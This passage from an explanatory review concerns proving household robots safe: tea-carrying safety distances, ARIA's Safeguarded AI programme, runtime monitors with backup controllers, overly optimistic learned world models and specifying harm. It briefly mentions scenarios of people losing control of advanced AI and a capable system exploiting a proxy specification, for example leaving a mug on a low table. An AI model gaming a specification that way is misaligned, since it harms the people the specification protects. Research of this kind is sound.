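The best answer to this argument is that success rates are uninformative only when the test conditions are poorly chosen. When Gerigk and colleagues crossed the camera position with the instruction, a robot that followed the camera failed every time, so the success rate became informative. Testing the two invented robots only on heavy objects would distinguish them just as clearly. Such tests don't require looking inside the network, and proponents of the argument also recommend this kind of controlled variation.

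Another experiment by Agia and colleagues shows that physical factors need as much care as visual ones. A robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, either by sliding it or by first picking it up and placing it closer. Two thirds of the demonstrations used sliding. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable without changing how the bin looked. The robot kept sliding it and failed every time. With better demonstrations selected by CUPID, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs, mainly by picking the bin up more often.

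This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the robot responds to weight. The robot couldn't see the change, and picking up the bin works with either distribution of weight. A test for this response would also need a bin too heavy to lift, which the robot would have to slide. A robot with the right causal knowledge would try lifting or sliding, notice that it wasn't working, and switch to the other.

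### A test that would decide the question

A decisive test would use a large controller that has already been trained. People other than its developers would choose which factors to change, including weight, friction, backgrounds and wording, and the developers would disclose which of these they had varied in training. The testers would combine each setting of a factor with each task, so that a controller relying on a shortcut would act differently from one relying on the cause. They would include both changes that should alter the robot's action and changes that shouldn't, and record what the robot attempted as well as whether it succeeded.

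If the controller did nearly as well on factors its developers had never varied as on those they had, that would be strong evidence that broad training can teach a controller to act on causes. There would then be little reason to build in an explicit causal model for this purpose. If controllers instead kept failing on each factor until someone deliberately varied it, developers would still have to work out what the robot should respond to and what it should ignore. Even without drawing a causal graph, they would need much of the knowledge that goes into one.

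## Where the model and the specification in a guarantee come from

Even a robot that responds to the right causes can hurt people. Proving that it won't requires a model of the world and a specification of harm. For the car approaching a stop sign, the model came from elementary mechanics, and the specification was a single inequality. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can supply either one for homes, streets and workshops.

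### What a proof about a mug of tea would assume

Consider a robot that carries a mug of hot tea across a kitchen where a small child is playing. Its developers want to prove that when the child comes into view, the robot can always stop before the child reaches it. Let v be the robot's speed, τ the delay before it brakes, b its braking rate and c the child's top speed. The robot needs τ + v/b seconds to stop, and the child may be running towards it, so when the child comes into view, the distance between them must be at least

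d = vτ + v²/(2b) + c(τ + v/b)

The tea limits b, because its surface tilts when the robot brakes. In a mug with a radius of 4 centimetres, filled to 2 centimetres below the rim, the tea reaches the rim at a steady deceleration of 4.9 m/s², half the acceleration due to gravity. Sudden braking makes the tea slosh about twice as high, so the developers might set b to 2 m/s². At 0.5 m/s with a 0.2-second delay, the robot stops within 0.45 seconds and 16 centimetres. The required distance is 39 centimetres if the child crawls at 0.5 m/s, but 1.06 metres if the child runs at 2 m/s.

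The arithmetic is easy, but it rests on many assumptions:

| Assumption | Possible support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Braking rate on this floor | Braking tests, dry and wet | Measured |
| Delay before braking | Timing tests on the robot | Measured |
| Acceleration at which the tea spills | Mechanics, given the mug's shape and how full it is | Bounded |
| Friction between gripper and mug | Tests on known mugs, with a low value for wet ones | Bounded |
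| Child's top speed | Data on how fast children run | Bounded |
| Error in the distance to a detected child | Comparison with known distances | Bounded |
| Chance that the sensors miss the child | Trials in other kitchens | Guessed for this kitchen |
| What the child will do | Observation of other children | Guessed |
| Nothing else matters, such as a dog or a loose rug | Accident reports | Guessed |

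Recordings of people can mislead developers about several of these. Videos of parents carrying tea might show that children rarely run into the parents. But parents also watch their children and call out warnings, and a robot that did neither might have many more collisions.

### The optimistic programme

Dalrymple and colleagues think adequate models and specifications are attainable. They rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The lowest level is having no model, and the next is a trained black-box simulator. Above these are machine-learned causal models tested against models from the scientific literature, then causal models fully audited by human experts, then models proven to be sound abstractions of physical laws. The top level is a proof that holds in every possible world and so needs no model. Developers can mix levels, for example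 by combining a rigorous model of the sensors with a looser model of the people.

They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable. They suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The formula for d does this by assuming that the child can run in any direction, up to a maximum speed.

This caution slows the robot. Suppose a child could be hidden behind a doorway 80 centimetres from the robot. By the formula, the robot may move at 0.31 m/s if children run at up to 2 m/s, and at 0.12 m/s if they run at up to 3 m/s. If they can reach 4 m/s, it must stay still.

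Some critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose the robot takes ten steps per second and ε is one in a million. For a one-minute trip, the guaranteed probability is 99.94%. For a year of work at an hour a day, or about 13 million steps, the guaranteed probability is about 0.0002%. The robot may do far better than this, since most model errors hurt nobody, but the proof can't show it. Guaranteeing 99% over the year would require an ε below one in a billion.

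They also argue that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a world predictable enough to model. This may be a good answer for the scenarios they have in mind, in which people lose control of advanced AI, but a robot can spill tea on a child without a complicated plan. Finally, they reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This applies to robots too, because a developer who relies on a record of clean trials also assumes something about children, but may never have written it down.

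One of the paper's examples is household robots. The specification is to do various chores while ensuring that no harm comes to people, and the world model covers the layouts of homes and the robot's limits. The paper doesn't explain how to make either one formal.

Dalrymple launched a research programme on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate AI controlling physical systems under quantitative safety guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped a planned track on specialised machine learning because he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing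 models and proofs, then cancelled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus.

Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). The programme's leaders still hope to move from software to physical systems, but "robotics in human environments" appears only in an appendix of possible applications. ARIA said it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change is not evidence that homes are impossible to model. But because of the change, the programme is unlikely to show whether homes can be modelled before it ends in late 2027.

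Proofs are getting easier to produce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the company needed only four weeks to prove several security properties of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, using AI agents with human review. When the company ran the system on older versions with known faults, the system found them. But this proof is about software, which already consists of symbols, so nobody had to measure a floor or predict what a child would do. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and ARIA is funding tools that help people write and audit both. For the tea robot, easier proofs would not change any row of the table.

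### What the sceptics doubt

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody will soon obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail from its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

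He also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model and that nobody could collect the initial data such a model would need. He says that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on the essay replied that Dalrymple and colleagues propose something much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

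The tea robot example supports the commenter's point. Its proof requires an upper limit on how fast a child can run, which can be correct even if nobody can predict what the child will do. But Dickson's point about starting data still applies, because the robot has to know where the child is. If it doesn't, it must treat every hidden space as occupied and may hardly be able to move.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification and favours a mix of approaches, but thinks many papers claim far too much for it.

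Some machine-learning researchers worry instead about situations that nobody anticipated. Developers can measure familiar sensor noise and allow for it. But a robot has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar before it can respond cautiously, and it can do that only if its internal encoding distinguishes the situation from familiar ones. If a child wearing a cardboard box produces the same encoding as an ordinary box, no alarm based on that encoding will go off. Training on more varied images makes such cases rarer, but nobody knows how to prove that none remain. These researchers conclude that safety in an open world can't be proved outright, and that developers should state their assumptions and try to reduce them.

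### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

Fulton and colleagues accept that models of the world will be wrong and propose checking the models' assumptions continually during operation. They consider purely statistical evidence impractical, partly because even a small modification would require developers to recertify the whole system. They leave the main controller as an end-to-end network and put a model-based shield around it.

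A monitor also needs a way to respond when reality doesn't match the model. Fulton and colleagues want the system to work out why its predictions failed, build a better model and generate new control logic with a new proof. A kitchen robot would have to do all of this while holding hot tea near a child. They tried part of it in what they call exploratory experiments with the Atari game Road Runner. Their program received a list of its possible actions, had to learn their effects, and arrived at far better safety rules than those based on prior assumptions.

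A prepared fallback is faster. In their self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues combine monitors with a backup system that has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions. Ammann describes a similar combination of main controller, monitor and backup, with a certificate for the whole. Such a system is safe under these conditions:

- While the model's assumptions hold, the main proof applies.
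- When an assumption fails, the monitor detects this within a known time.
- From every state the robot could reach in that time, the backup can keep it safe without the failed assumption.

The detection time matters on a wet floor, for example. If spilled water halves the robot's braking rate to 1 m/s², the required distance from a running child rises from 1.06 to 1.63 metres. A monitor can compare the actual braking rate with the assumed one only while the robot is braking. If the robot doesn't brake hard until a child appears 1.1 metres away, the alarm comes too late. Developers could make the robot test its brakes gently every metre or so, or have it always keep the distance that a wet floor requires.

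Some failures produce no mismatch. If a child is hidden behind a sofa, every camera image agrees with a model in which the kitchen is empty. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) calls it a silent failure when a robot carries on confidently with a wrong picture of the world. The paper, whose author runs a company that works on this problem, proposes allowing an action only if it is safe in every state compatible with the evidence. In its example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a 20-centimetre margin, but its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of free space because part of the scene is hidden. The robot should slow down or stop, even if its map shows a clear aisle. This rule would also handle the child behind the sofa, but only if the developers count hidden areas as possibly occupied, which is again an assumption about the world.

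The fallback then has to handle whatever remains. Stopping is a poor fallback for the tea robot, because the child can still run into it or pull at its arm. Raising the mug out of reach and standing still would be better. A proof that this manoeuvre is safe would assume that the arm works, that the grip holds and that nobody knocks the robot over. Developers can test the first two assumptions and limit the third to pushes of a certain strength, such as the hardest push a child can give. The resulting guarantee covers much less than "the robot never harms anyone", but its assumptions are much easier to support.

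### Whether a learned world model can fill the gap

If nobody can write the model by hand, developers could train one. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn how scenes usually develop, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an action. A proof about a controller needs an action-conditioned model, and its predictions must also be right for actions that don't appear in the training data.

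Suppose developers record 10,000 people carrying tea, all of whom walk carefully and spill nothing. A model that always predicts "no spill" makes no errors on held-out recordings. It also predicts "no spill" for a robot that swings the mug at full speed, so a proof based on the model would show that swinging is safe.

Measurements suggest that existing world models have this weakness. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tested six models trained on expert demonstrations. Their predictions got worse for actions that were feasible but unlike the experts', and tests that used only expert actions had not revealed this. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) similarly concludes that a model's accuracy in replaying recordings doesn't show that it can evaluate a controller. The models it used for comparison often overestimated success, because their videos looked plausible even when the actions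 were poor.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measured this optimism directly. The researchers took successful demonstrations, altered the actions by varying amounts, and ran them in a simulator or on a real robot. On 484 held-out failures, a model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted something resembling success 80% of the time. Four models trained on other altered demonstrations did so 30% to 43% of the time.

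Altering an action while keeping the starting situation the same is an intervention. In the study, training on the altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the values assigned to successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for training on the same number of failures per task from ordinary controller runs. The paper warns that low optimism isn't enough by itself, since a model that always predicted failure would have none.

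*DreamTrue* (2026) also improved its predictions with training on altered actions. It compared predicted and actual outcomes for four VLAs on three two-armed tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. For a controller that actually succeeds 10% of the time, the line fitted to the baseline model's predictions gives a success rate of about 18%, because the model showed failed grasps as completed tasks. The improved model's line gives about 9%. Its average error across the 24 combinations of task, version and controller was still 7.08 percentage points, down from 12.92, but its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall bias of 0.42 points.

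A model can also predict the right success rate for the wrong reasons. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven world models show controllers failing at the same stage of a task as in reality. All seven did this poorly, including the one that tracked success rates best. The models also failed to show reliably when changes to a scene turn success into failure, which developers need to know if they want a safety margin. In these tests, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change in success rate.

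Too much optimism is the worst kind of model error for a guarantee, because it can let a developer prove that a dangerous robot is safe. A pessimistic model might only keep the developer from proving that a safe robot is safe. As with surrogate cameras, a low average error doesn't remove this risk, and nobody has bounded the largest error of a big video model. Verifiers also can't yet compute bounds through networks of that size.

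Learned models can still help people build the model for a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write probabilistic programs, which experts can read and correct. Developers can also use a video model only to find possible failures, which they then test on the real robot. An error in the video model would then waste a test but wouldn't invalidate a proof.

### Specifying what the robot must not hit

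"Do not hit a person" is harder to formalise than it seems. While the robot moves, its distance from every person must stay above zero, but a camera supplies only pixels, and a learned network has to find the people in them.

Developers could define a person as anything the detector labels as one. A verifier might then prove that the robot avoids everything with that label, but the proof wouldn't cover a child under a blanket whom the detector missed. Specifications of this kind, which use logic for the overall rule and neural networks for human concepts, rank about halfway up Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

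Alternatively, developers can define safety in terms of where people really are. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this is possible even when nobody can formally define correct object detection. The specification then has the right meaning, but the model needs a limit on the detector's errors. An error rate per image isn't enough, because the errors may not be independent. If a detector misses a child in one of every 1,000 images and its errors are independent, it will miss the same child in five consecutive images only once in 10^15 cases. But if the child is under a blanket, the detector may miss them in every image.

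Fulton and colleagues suggest proving properties that don't require a definition of a person. One is object permanence, the principle that things still exist when they move out of sight. A robot with this property would still take into account a child who had crawled behind the sofa. Current tools can't yet verify such properties, they note, because the tools that handle large image networks don't handle change over time. Their own game-playing program uses a simpler method, which they also haven't verified. It finds objects by matching them to stored templates, which suits a game where a car always looks the same.

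Developers can sometimes avoid the need for the robot to recognise objects. A robot that must not touch anything needs only distance sensors, so it avoids a child inside a cardboard box just as it avoids any other child. A robot carrying hot tea can instead keep it a metre away from every object it has not identified as harmless. Most of its recognition mistakes will then cause only needless detours, although it can still mistake a child for furniture. This rule is impractical when the robot has to hand someone the tea.

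Distance is also only a proxy for harm. The robot could stay a metre from the child throughout, put the mug on the edge of a low table and leave. This would satisfy the specification, but the child could still pull the mug down. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies tend to fail when a capable system optimises for them. Developers can add a rule about low tables only if they anticipate the problem.

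A specification can instead refer to harm itself. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This is a counterfactual claim, so checking it requires a causal model with fully specified mechanisms. Somebody must also define what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. If it had stayed in its charging station, there might have been no tea in the kitchen, or a tired parent might have carried the tea past the child. The same robot could fail the specification under the first assumption and pass it under the second.
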